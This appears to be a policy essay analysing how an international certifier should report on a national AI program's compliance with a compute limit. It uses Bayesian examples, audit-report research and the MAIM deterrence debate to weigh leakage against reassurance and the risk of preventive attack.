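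Whether one state is ahead or behind is a much smaller secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the history of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan notes that labs rarely share such data. The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above the best one Anthropic had released, so a few points on a chart were enough to reveal the lead.

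Anthropic published the charts voluntarily, after OpenAI had released similar data and proposed common limits based partly on loss. The companies evidently thought the benefits outweighed giving up secrecy, but neither expected a competitor to attack its data centers. A rival state that learns it is behind may become more afraid of waiting, and so be willing to attack at a lower estimated probability of a breach. A pass could have this effect while also reducing the rival's estimate of that probability.

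Data center locations are useful mainly to an attacker. Baker and colleagues consider the risk of disclosing them manageable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and suggest that deterrence and physical protection could reduce it further. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because each superpower could expect nuclear retaliation for attacking the other's bases, whereas a state that sabotaged a data center might expect to remain unidentified. Satellites can already find large data centers, so the sensitive fact is which one's loss would harm the program most. A pass/fail verdict for the whole program does not reveal this, but a confidential report probably would.

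### Defenses and their costs

The parties can stop a rival from searching for a hidden number by fixing the thresholds in advance. If the agreement allows only the question about 10²⁶, the rival cannot follow a pass with a question about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But a fixed threshold can become outdated. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's disclosure about training compute is very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's models and that the strongest may have used more. Even so, a limit of 10²⁶ would have allowed some models that advanced the frontier, which makes a pass less reassuring. The parties could agree at the start on a schedule of falling limits. Each step would reveal something, but the rival could not choose the steps in response to earlier verdicts.

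They could also limit the number of questions. With four pass/fail answers a year, a recipient gets at most 4 bits from the verdicts. But the rival may have no questions left when it needs an answer. If it had used them up before it intercepted the message about a "big run", it could not ask whether Harrow's power use had climbed at 2 a.m., and would have to decide with its suspicion unresolved. Keeping one question in reserve would help, but answering it would reveal up to one more bit.

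If the certifier always reports on fixed dates, nobody can draw conclusions from a delay. Similarly, if it spends equal time at every center, the length of a visit won't reveal where it has questions, although it will waste some time at centers where it has none. The main drawback of fixed dates is late warning. With quarterly reports, a breach that inspectors discovered the day after a verdict would stay secret for three months, and a rival that knows this will be less reassured by a pass as the weeks go by. Allowing early reports of confirmed breaches would solve most of this problem without revealing anything the rival wasn't meant to learn. Another drawback is that the certifier would have to issue a verdict on the due date even if engineers were about to recover missing logs.

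A single verdict for the whole program hides which center has a problem. Separate pass/fail verdicts for Harrow's four centers have 16 possible combinations and can convey up to 4 bits, whereas a single verdict conveys at most 1. However, a false alarm at any center then fails the whole program, so if each center has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the program has a 19% chance. The rival also can't tell whether the problem is at a minor center or the largest one, so it may assume the worst.

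Database designers sometimes protect secrets by deliberately giving some wrong answers. One of Soares and colleagues' examples is a health database that gives the true answer with probability 2/3 and the opposite answer otherwise. If the two answers are equally likely to begin with, each reply conveys only about 0.08 bits. This method would be dangerous for a certifier because it would fail one innocent program in three, and a fail could trigger an attack. For example, if a rival puts the chance of a breach at 30% and would attack above 25%, a randomized pass lowers its estimate to 18% and it waits, but a randomized fail raises its estimate to 46% and it attacks.

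## How far each form reassures

A certifier that leaks nothing is still useless if its verdicts don't reassure the rival. How much a verdict reassures depends on how often the certifier would have caught a breach, whether the recipient trusts the certifier, and whether people understand the verdict. The effects of the first two can be calculated. There is experimental evidence on the third, but it comes from investors, members of the public and officials answering surveys, not from people deciding whether to go to war.

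### What a pass is worth

Suppose a rival puts the chance of a breach at 10% before the inspection. It knows that the certifier fails 80% of programs that are in breach and, by mistake, 5% of programs that comply. Among 1,000 such programs, 100 are in breach, and the certifier passes 20 of them. It also passes 855 of the 900 that comply. After a pass, the chance of a breach is therefore

20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

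The certifier fails the other 80 programs in breach and 45 compliant ones, so after a fail the chance is 80/125, or 64%.

A pass lowers the rival's estimate by about 8 percentage points and a fail raises it by 54, but passes are seven times as common, so the rival should expect no change on average. If it expected an inspection to lower its estimate, it should lower the estimate before the inspectors arrive. But a state that knows it complies has a 95% chance of passing, so it can expect the rival's estimate to fall, on average, from 10% to 5.4%.

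Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the certifier is captured, that is, it secretly serves the inspected state and passes every program. A program in breach then passes 44% of the time instead of 20%, so a pass is less reassuring and leaves the rival's estimate of the chance of a breach at about 4.8%. A fail still raises that estimate to 64%, because a captured certifier never issues one.

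The table repeats the calculation for certifiers that catch different shares of breaches.

| Breaches caught | Estimate after a pass, certifier trusted | Estimate after a pass, 30% chance of capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 3.3% |

The value of a pass depends on which row applies, and the rival can't tell that from the pass alone. If it thinks the certifier is equally likely to catch 20% or 95% of breaches, a pass brings its estimate to 4.7% whichever rate is correct. This gives a state too much credit for a superficial inspection and far too little for a very thorough one. Publishing the assurance level along with the pass would correct this.

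More thorough inspections do not solve the problem in the last column. Even if inspections caught every breach, a rival with an attack threshold of 2.5% would still attack after a pass, because the certifier might be captured. If they caught 80% of breaches, the rival's estimate of the chance of capture would have to fall from 30% to about 2% before a pass prevented an attack. A confidential report might lower that estimate, because the rival's experts could examine the evidence themselves.

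### Passes and grades in an investment game

These calculations assume that recipients reason correctly. The most direct evidence on how people respond to different forms of verdict comes from accounting. Bowlin, Pickerd and Rimkus (2025), in *The Merits of a Pass-Fail Audit Report*, had 264 people play an online investment game for real money. The players formed 88 groups, each with a manager, an auditor and an investor, and played six rounds:

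1. The manager privately learned the true value of an asset, between 1 and 100, and proposed a reported value at least that high.
2. The auditor, who knew only a 40-point range that contained the true value, accepted the proposal or bargained over it. Auditors lost points for each rejection and for any exaggeration in the final figure.
3. The investor saw the agreed figure and the auditor's opinion, then chose how many of 100 points to invest. The chance of winning equaled the true value, so an asset worth 70 paid off 70% of the time. The best policy was to invest everything if the true value was above 66 and nothing otherwise.

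The groups differed only in the opinions the auditor could give. In the must-pass version, the auditor could only call the figure "reasonable", much as US regulators accept only clean audit opinions from listed companies. In the pass/fail version, "not reasonable" was also possible. In the graded version, the auditor rated the figure's reasonableness from 1 to 10.

| Result | Must-pass | Pass/fail | Grade from 1 to 10 |
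| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between reported value and investment | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Extra points invested per extra point of reported value | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Points wrongly invested or held back, out of 100 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Managers and auditors agreed on similar figures in all three versions, so investors who saw grades had equally good figures but made worse use of them. A low grade should have mattered a good deal when the reported value was 90 but hardly at all when it was 20, because the asset was a bad buy anyway. These investors simply invested more when the grade was higher. Auditors tended to give lower grades to higher figures, so the two signals partly canceled out. Investors in the pass/fail version seem to have done better. They invested about 25 points less after a "not reasonable" opinion on a high figure and made no such cut for a low one,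 although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

A rival could misjudge the risk by looking at a reliability grade without the figure it applies to. Suppose Harrow's government declares the size of its largest training run and the certifier grades the declaration's reliability at 6 out of 10. That should worry the rival if the declared figure is 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the limit of 10²⁶. It should worry the rival much less if the figure is 2 × 10²⁵, because the true figure would have to be five times as large to break the rule. A certifier that states the probability of a breach prevents this mistake by taking both the figure and its reliability into account. The rival must still take a similar step and combine that probability with its own intelligence.

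Pass/fail did no better than must-pass, which surprised Bowlin and colleagues. They had expected a pass to be more convincing when the auditor could have failed the figure, and they suspect most investors didn't think through the bargaining between the other two players. A government would probably notice if a certifier never failed anyone, but the result suggests the public might not.

The players had no special training, spent about half an hour on the game and earned $9.62 on average. They couldn't ask what a 6 meant or hire somebody to work it out. The experiment shows that a finer scale can make decisions worse even when it carries more information, but not whether a defense ministry with weeks to study a grade would make the same mistake. The investors who had invested before, about half of them, handled the grades no better than the others, but buying shares is very different from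 analyzing intelligence. The findings probably apply best to the legislators, journalists and voters who would read a public grade and put pressure on the people deciding.

### Adding detail to a pass

Since 2013, auditors of large companies listed in London have had to write longer reports, which give the usual opinion and also describe the most serious risks of error in the accounts. Nearly 70 other jurisdictions have adopted similar rules, according to *The art of conversation* (Minutti-Meza, 2021).

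Investors have reacted little to the additions to audit reports. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2022), in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, found no immediate or delayed reaction in British share prices. They calculate that they could have detected a price change of about 0.19% for each additional risk, so they are unlikely to have missed a substantial one. The risks were relevant, but investors seem to have known about them already, mostly from the companies' earlier announcements and annual reports. In the United States, Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023), in *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, concluded that the disclosures gave the market no new information on average. Huang, in *Do Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Impact Investor Behavior?*, also found no significant average effect on share prices.

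This is partly because auditors avoid writing anything unusual. In *Old Institutions, New Report*, Griffith, Rousseau and Zehms gathered data from 30 senior American auditors and found that their most important informal rule was "don't be an outlier". The auditors matched other firms in the number, topics and wording of the risks they reported. They also warned management early, which gave companies time to publish the same information themselves. Minutti-Meza points out that auditors gain little from being forthcoming and may end up in disputes with clients or in court. In its 2016 report on Carillion, a British contractor that collapsed in 2018, the auditor KPMG listed contract revenue and goodwill among the main risks. Alleged irregularities later came to light in these areas, but Minutti-Meza thinks the wording was unlikely to make investors look harder.

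A certifier reporting on both American and Chinese programs might face similar pressure. If it listed four doubts about one program and nine about the other, the government with nine would demand an explanation, and the certifier could most easily avoid the argument by making the two reports look alike.

Detail can also alarm people. *Critical Audit Matters* (Klevak, Livnat and colleagues, 2022) examined the first American companies whose auditors had to disclose such matters, and found that share prices were more volatile where auditors had disclosed more. A follow-up, *Unintended Effects of Critical Audit Matters* (2024), notes that these companies also had lower returns. Klevak and colleagues suspect that investors mistook a long disclosure for a sign of a risky business. But the companies with long disclosures may have been riskier in ways the study didn't capture, and the study period,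 July 2019 to May 2020, included the start of the pandemic. Auditors seem to have responded to the evidence. Those of large companies reported fewer critical audit matters after it emerged, according to Bucknell University's *Auditors dialed back mandated disclosures* (2023).

If the same thing happened at Harrow, the rival might find a full account of the nine missing days more worrying than the 10% estimate, even though the estimate already allowed for them. A certifier that saw this would be tempted to leave the next gap out of its report.

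China is the main exception. Goh, Li and Wang (2019), in *Informativeness of the expanded audit report*, compared companies listed in both mainland China and Hong Kong with other mainland companies, which had to adopt the longer reports a year later. After the change, investors traded more when annual reports came out, and share prices responded more strongly to earnings. There was little or no sign of larger price changes around the reports' release. The effects were greater for companies that were smaller, not state-owned or followed by fewer analysts. Goh explains in Pallister (2024), *Do Chinese investors trust expanded audit reports?*, that investors value the detail more where other information is poor. But Goh and colleagues mention a study of companies listed in Hong Kong that found no such effect.

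A rival assessing Harrow is more like the Chinese investors than the British ones, because it can't learn from annual reports or analysts what happened in the fourth data center. The better its spies are, the more it resembles the British investors, for whom the detail is accurate but adds little to what they already know.

### Misread probability words

When a certifier grades in words, readers attach different odds to the same phrase, as Kent found. Researchers have since studied this problem on a much larger scale using reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a chance of more than 90% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%.

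In a 2014 study, Budescu and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what such phrases meant, as Verma, Howgego and Padma report. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University. Only 27% of people read the phrases as the IPCC intended, and adding the numbers raised this to just 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. People tended to read phrases for high probabilities as lower than intended, and phrases for low probabilities as higher.

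The second error is the dangerous one for certification. If readers misjudged "very unlikely" by as much as they misjudged "very likely", they would think it meant a chance of about 30%, when it means one below 10%. A rival willing to attack at 25% would then have reason to attack a program that the certifier had meant to clear. Interpretations also vary widely between individuals, and Juanchich (2020) notes that some people think "unlikely" means a 5% chance while others think it means 50%. Interpretations among the Chinese public have differed more from the IPCC's definitions than those among the British public, which is awkward for a certifier that would have to report in both Chinese and English.

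Badly chosen words can also damage trust in the people who use them. Researchers at the University of Essex surveyed more than 4,000 people in the UK and found that some of the IPCC's terms made scientists seem "divided", according to Youboox's *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025). A rival reading a certifier's report might likewise think the inspectors had disagreed about Harrow when they were only uncertain.

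Testing what people take each term to mean can partly remedy this problem. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from such evidence, and readers understood them better than the scales used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. A certifier could run the same kind of study on officials from each recipient state, in their own language, before choosing its phrases.

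### How officials handle numbers

Officials may also be more cautious when they read numbers. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) asked national security officials, most of them military officers, to consider fictional decisions such as whether to launch a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site, and others read that the chance was 65%. In a group of 199, average support for acting was 5.3 on a seven-point scale with words and 4.5 with numbers. Support for waiting for more information was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. In a second group, of 208, support for acting did not differ significantly overall between words and numbers.

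The experiment doesn't quite show that a rival would be more willing to wait after reading "10%" than after reading "very unlikely", which is the result that would help a certifier. In the rescue scenario, the number drew attention to the chance that the hostages were somewhere else and the mission would fail. A certifier's number would instead draw attention to the chance that the threat was real, which could make a nervous official more eager to act.

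When Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked officials to estimate probabilities themselves, using percentages made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) measured this overconfidence by asking 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners how likely it was that statements about military, economic and political affairs were true. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. About two thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

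A certifier's staff would come from similar backgrounds. If they had the same bias, about a third of the programs they gave a 10% chance of being in breach would actually be in breach, and a rival with a 25% threshold for attacking would wait when, by its own standards, it should attack. Using words instead of numbers would not help, because Friedman found the same bias in both. Training helped a little. Officials who spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence had an average error score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, but answering 50% every time would have produced a lower error score of 0.25.

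Those were quick answers to a survey, whereas inspectors would have months and many records to study. More careful work can produce different results. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident. He also cautions that the survey results may not apply to states such as China that don't send officials to NATO's colleges.

### Expert readers

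Supporters of detailed reports can reply that most of this evidence is about readers other than governments. Unlike an ordinary investor, a government has full-time analysts who can check a report against its own intelligence.

*The informational content of key audit matters* (Küster, Steindl and Göttsche, 2025) provides some of the best support for this reply. The researchers trained a language model on European audit reports and tested whether auditors' comments on goodwill (the premium paid to buy another company) could predict whether the company would later write that goodwill down. The predictions were much better than chance, and the comments contained information that the companies' own disclosures did not. Removing the numbers from the text reduced the model's predictive power by up to 6%, while scrambling the words reduced it by 23%. The most useful passages described how the company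 and the auditor had exercised judgment. At Harrow, the equivalent would be the certifier's reasons for believing the staff's account of a storage failure, which neither a pass nor a percentage would include. Only smaller companies' share prices reacted in the short term to what the model found; investors in larger companies seem to have anticipated it.

But experts can misread detail too. Köhler, Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis (2020), in *The Effects of Key Audit Matters on the Auditor's Report's Communicative Value*, showed investment professionals and ordinary investors one of two auditor's comments on a company's goodwill. One suggested that even small changes in the company's assumptions could force a write-down, and the other that only large changes could. The professionals who read the more worrying comment thought better of the company's economic situation, perhaps because they took the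 auditor's frankness as a sign of careful work. Ordinary investors did not react to the difference.

The analysts who read the report also don't decide whether to attack. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, some analysts put the chance that he was there at 40% and the deputy director of the CIA put it at 60%, according to KUNC's *In facing national security dilemmas, CIA puts probabilities into words* (2014). President Obama later described it as "a 55-45 situation" and, by other accounts, treated it as a coin flip. A confidential report on Harrow could produce a similar spread. If three of the rival's agencies read it and gave estimates of 5%, 10% and 30%, a leader with a threshold of 25% could find support for either decision. The certifier should put its own probability in the report, so that an agency that estimates 30% has to explain where it disagrees.

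## How an unclear verdict could lead to a preventive attack

The earlier arithmetic gave the certifier only two outcomes, pass and fail. Suppose it can also report that it doesn't know. A rival that puts the chance of a breach at 10% expects 100 out of 1,000 programs like Harrow to be in breach, and it knows how often the certifier reaches each verdict:

| Verdict | If the program is in breach | If it complies | Programs out of 1,000 | Chance of a breach after the verdict |
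| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 20% | 80% | 740 | 2.7% |
| Inconclusive | 30% | 17% | 183 | 16% |
| Fail | 50% | 3% | 77 | 65% |

Of the 183 programs with an inconclusive verdict, 153 comply, or about five in six. The verdict still raises the probability that a program is in violation, because violators are nearly twice as likely as compliant programs to receive it.

If the rival attacks when it thinks the chance of a breach is above 25%, it attacks only after a fail. If the loss it fears from a breach doubles, this threshold falls to 12.5%, and it also attacks after an inconclusive verdict. Without an inspection, it would have put the chance of a breach at 10% and waited. At the lower threshold, inspections lead it to attack 260 of the 1,000 programs, including 180 that comply.

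The loss a rival expects can double even if nothing changes at Harrow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things that rivals of the United States may doubt: whether AI can give one state a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use the advantage to threaten their survival. If a rival thinks each has an independent one-half chance of being true, it expects one eighth of the full loss. Becoming certain of any one of them raises this to a quarter, and an impressive weapons test might be enough to make it certain. Patell and Guest conclude, more hopefully, that these doubts mean modest reassurance might keep a rival below the threshold for war.

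A rival can also choose something less damaging than war. The unreliable cyberattack in the first table had a threshold of 10%, so an estimate of 16% would justify it even without extra fear.

Under a strict pass/fail scheme, the certifier must either pass or fail the 183 doubtful programs. If it passes them, a program with a pass has a 5.4% chance of being in breach, and even the more fearful rival leaves the doubtful programs alone, including the 30 violators. If it fails them, a program with a fail has a 31% chance of being in breach, and the rival attacks them at either threshold. A stated percentage lets the rival distinguish doubtful programs from clear failures, but this prevents an attack on the doubtful ones only if the rival's threshold is above 16%, their chance of being in breach.

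A confidential report would divide the 183 doubtful programs further. Suppose the details show that the gaps look like accidents in 120 programs, each with a 5% chance of a breach, and like tampering in the other 63, each with a 38% chance. A rival that attacks when the chance of a breach exceeds 12.5% would then attack 63 programs instead of 183. A rival with a threshold of 25%, which would have attacked none, would attack the same 63.

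Violators have a reason to aim for an inconclusive verdict, because it is safer for them than a fail. If the rival believes that violators erase enough logs to get an inconclusive verdict 60% of the time instead of 30%, it will put the chance of a breach after such a verdict at 28%. A rival that attacks when this chance reaches 25% will then attack, and most of its targets will be states that really had a storage failure.

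### Late, missing and withdrawn certificates

A certificate that fails to arrive on time can alarm a rival more than an inconclusive one, and the delay is more dangerous if the certifier is known for being punctual. Suppose the certifier is late with 5% of compliant programs, because of illness or bad weather, and with 30% of those in breach, because their staff obstruct inspectors or dispute the findings. A rival that had put the chance of a breach at 10% would raise its estimate to 40% if the certificate didn't arrive by the due date. If the certifier were late with 20% of compliant programs, the estimate would rise only to 14%.

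How a rival interprets a missing certificate depends largely on whether it expected one. If there had never been a scheme, the rival would infer nothing from the lack of a certificate. Once Harrow has received eight quarterly certificates, however, it will draw conclusions if the ninth doesn't arrive. The inspected state can't restore the earlier calm by leaving the scheme, because Harrow can't tell from outside whether it left to hide a breach or because the certifier's staff had leaked its secrets.

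A withdrawn certificate is even harder to interpret. The certifier may have found evidence of a breach, discovered a fault in its own equipment, or lost access to the site. If a power meter was faulty, the certificates of all other programs checked with the same model of meter also become unreliable, and several rivals may become nervous at once. A certifier that expected this might delay admitting the fault, and a rival that suspected such delays would trust old certificates less.

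### Unstated gravity, deadlines and hidden chips

A bare fail doesn't show how serious the breach is. The loss of 100 in the base case could be an average across very different breaches. Suppose nine in ten go slightly over the compute limit and would cause the rival a loss of 10, while one in ten goes far over it and would cause a loss of 910. The rival would not attack over a breach it knew to be minor, because attacking brings a loss of 20 and would avert a loss of only 0.8 × 10 = 8. After a bare fail, it knows only that there is a 65% chance of a breach of unknown size. An attack then averts an average loss of 0.65 × 0.8 × 100 = 52, so the rival attacks all 77 failed programs, of which about five are in grave breach.

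Doubt about a rival's AI program is more dangerous when a government thinks it has little time to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants based their advice to the US government on how much time they thought it had to respond to a rival's advanced AI. Those who thought the first country to get such AI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to act in a crisis.

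However, only a severe deadline justifies attacking on an inconclusive verdict. The more fearful rival fears a loss of 200 and puts the chance of a violation at 16%, so attacking today gives it an expected loss of about 27. If the certifier can settle the matter in a week and the rival then attacks only a real violator, the expected loss is about 10. Waiting is better unless the delay would cut the chance of a successful attack from 80% to below 29%. A rival might believe it would if it thought Harrow was about to move its chips underground. It might also doubt that the certifier would settle anything in a week.

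An inspected state that expects a bad verdict may provoke a preventive attack by hiding or hardening its chips. Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), groups the ways to avert an attack into making it likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the attacker. Protecting the chips makes an attack more likely to fail, but it can also undo the reassurance. If satellite images show trucks leaving Harrow's fourth center after an inconclusive verdict, and the rival considers this three times as likely with a breach as without one, its estimate of the probability of a breach rises from 16% to 37%. However, a compliant state might also send out trucks if it feared an attack.

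The state could also hurry to finish its training run, or strike first. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it believes a breakthrough is close, and concludes that it must attack first.

### Where the line for sabotage would lie

Harrow's compute limit at least gives both governments the same threshold. Without an agreed standard, a rival has to decide for itself which activities justify sabotage and then detect them from outside. Writers on MAIM, the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues predict, have debated since early 2025 whether a rival can do this.

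*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the research nonprofit MIRI, sets out conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the red line, the activity that triggers a response. Nobody should be able to do what the line is meant to prevent without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand it. Dan Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line where thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, which he calls an intelligence recursion. MIRI objects that automation increases gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to judge both how automated the research is and what the models can do.

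AI Frontiers adds that the things a rival can most easily observe, such as chips and data centers, are unreliable signs of progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead. It might also miss a better algorithm. Senior American officials admitted that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised them in January 2025. Work spread over many laboratories is harder to follow, and spying on it can look like an attempt to steal the technology.

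Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the MAIM proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of them doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the power grid. Governments could start with a vague line and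 clarify in continuing talks how they would respond to particular developments. Delaney argues similarly in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that Russian aircraft would probably intrude more often if NATO countries guaranteed never to shoot, even though those countries haven't published the exact point at which they would.

A vague threshold is more useful for deterrence than for certification. It may make a state stay well below the threshold, but it also prevents a compliant state from knowing that it is safe, and it produces more inconclusive verdicts. METR could not determine whether Anthropic's models had crossed their early warning threshold, even with much better access to the company than any foreign spy would have. A certifier applying a similar standard to a national program might have to report "inconclusive" every quarter.

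MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. The compute limit at Harrow is a similar line and is easier to check, though AI Frontiers' point about algorithms applies to it too. MIRI also considers it circular to argue that threats of sabotage will make states accept inspection, because the threatening state must be able to monitor a red line before any inspectors arrive. A state that invites a certifier avoids this problem.

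According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the standoff also depends on security that keeps out terrorists but not rival states. Certification would let a state improve its security while still giving rivals some information about its program, but the rivals would be less able to sabotage it.

Estimates of the danger differ, partly because they measure different things. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, but he counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missiles. An unclear verdict therefore seems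 much more likely to set off a hidden attack than an open war. Burdette and Demelash also think that a state is more likely to fight to preserve its monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If they are right, the greatest danger may be that the leading state attacks after an inconclusive verdict on a program that is catching up.

### A rule that passes violators

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how far someone can influence a rational decision by choosing what evidence to gather. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who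 are innocent, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but convicting is still reasonable because an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty.

A certifier that cared only about preventing attacks could use the same method. The table uses a threshold of 25% for the rival and the base values for cost and success.

| What the certifier does | Chance of attack, rival starts at 40% | Rival's expected loss, starting at 40% | Chance of attack, rival starts at 10% |
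| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says nothing | 100% | 28 | 0% |
| Gives a perfectly accurate verdict | 40% | 16 | 10% |
| Passes all compliant programs and half of those in breach | 20% | 28 | 5% |

Out of 100 programs that a rival suspects at 40%, the last rule passes 60 that comply and 20 that don't. A pass then means a 25% chance of a breach, which is exactly the threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that someone who is indifferent does what the sender wants, so the rival waits. In practice, the certifier would pass slightly fewer violators to be safe. For a starting estimate *p* above a threshold *T*, the largest share of violators it can pass is

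T(1 − p) / [p(1 − T)]

and the chance of an attack is then (p − T) / (1 − T). For a rival with a threshold of 12.5%, the certifier can pass only 21% of violators, and the chance of an attack is 31%.

The certifier doesn't have to lie to follow such a rule. An inspection that catches half of all breaches and never raises a false alarm has the same effect, so a shallow inspection can prevent more attacks than a perfect one. If the rival initially puts the chance of a breach at 10%, it is already waiting, and no inspection can make an attack less likely than saying nothing would. This weakens the case for certifying a program before its rivals are worried about it. But an intercepted message could raise the rival's estimate to 40% overnight, and a certifier that had not inspected the program would then have nothing to report.

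The strongest objection to the rule is that it protects the programs the certifier exists to find. An accurate verdict already spares every compliant program from attack. The rule spares 20 more out of 100, all of them in breach. The rival's expected loss is 28, the same as with no certifier, so a rival that worked this out would have no reason to support the certifier. Similarly, Kamenica and Gentzkow find that when a seller decides how much customers may learn about a product, the best design for the seller leaves buyers with none of the benefit.

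The rule is also fragile, because a pass leaves the rival exactly at its threshold for attacking, so any further suspicion leads it to attack. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge knows the rule and trusts the prosecutor to follow it, but a rival may not trust the certifier. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the certifier is captured and passes everyone, a pass means a 30% chance of a breach. If instead it trusts the certifier but intercepts a message that is twice as likely with a breach as without one, the chance of a breach after a pass is 40%. States may also cheat more if they know that half of all breaches will pass. If this raises the rival's starting estimate of a breach from 40% to 50%, a pass means a 33% chance. In each of these cases, the rival attacks programs that passed as well as those that failed.

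Misjudging the rival's fear has the same result. Robertson shows that the prosecutor fails to persuade the judge if he underestimates how strongly the judge dislikes losses. Likewise, a certifier that designed its rule for a threshold of 25% would persuade nobody if the real threshold was 20%. Keeping the rule secret would only delay the problem, because a single leak would discredit every pass the certifier had issued.

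### Ways to make doubt less dangerous

A certifier could settle many doubts before issuing a verdict by telling the inspected state privately what is missing and giving it two weeks to respond. Suppose 120 of the 153 compliant programs in doubt recover their records and pass, while inspectors expose 15 of the 30 violators, which fail. Of the 48 programs left with an inconclusive verdict, 15, or 31%, are in breach. A rival that attacks when the chance of a breach is above 12.5% now attacks 33 compliant programs instead of 153. But a rival with a threshold of 25%, which would otherwise have attacked none of them, now attacks those 33 too, because a state that couldn't resolve the doubts in two weeks is more likely to be in breach.

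The two-week delay should apply to every program, even those without problems, because otherwise a delay would signal doubt. A violator could use the time to hide chips or finish its run. How much this matters depends on the speed of AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, in which case two weeks is a small concession. But MIRI notes that others think the recursion could move too fast for anyone to detect and respond, and then the delay could be fatal.

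Governments could also agree beforehand on what each outcome means and what happens next. For Harrow, the agreement might look like this:

| Outcome | Agreed meaning | Agreed response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inconclusive | Evidence is missing, and the certifier names the type | Harrow pauses its largest run, and inspectors return within 14 days |
| Late | Counts as inconclusive after ten days, never as a fail | The same |
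| Withdrawn | The certifier says whether the reason is new evidence, its own error or lost access | The same |
| Minor fail | The program slightly exceeded the limit | Harrow corrects the breach within 30 days |
| Grave fail | The program far exceeded the limit | Harrow switches off the chips involved, and the leaders talk at once |

The pause helps most because it removes the deadline that makes waiting look risky. But nobody can enforce these promises. A rival whose estimate is above its threshold still prefers to attack, and a certifier that can no longer monitor the fourth center may be unable to confirm that the run there has stopped. The rival could also exploit the pause by erasing Harrow's logs in a cyberattack, forcing an inconclusive verdict and gaining two weeks on its competitor.

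Fixed expiry dates would make withdrawals rarer, since a doubtful certificate would soon lapse anyway. The certifier could make each certificate valid for 120 days and replace it after 90, so that a delay of up to 30 days would leave no gap. But by day 120, the rival would be relying on evidence four months old. The certifier might also be tempted to let a certificate lapse quietly when it should announce a breach, and then every lapse would look suspicious.

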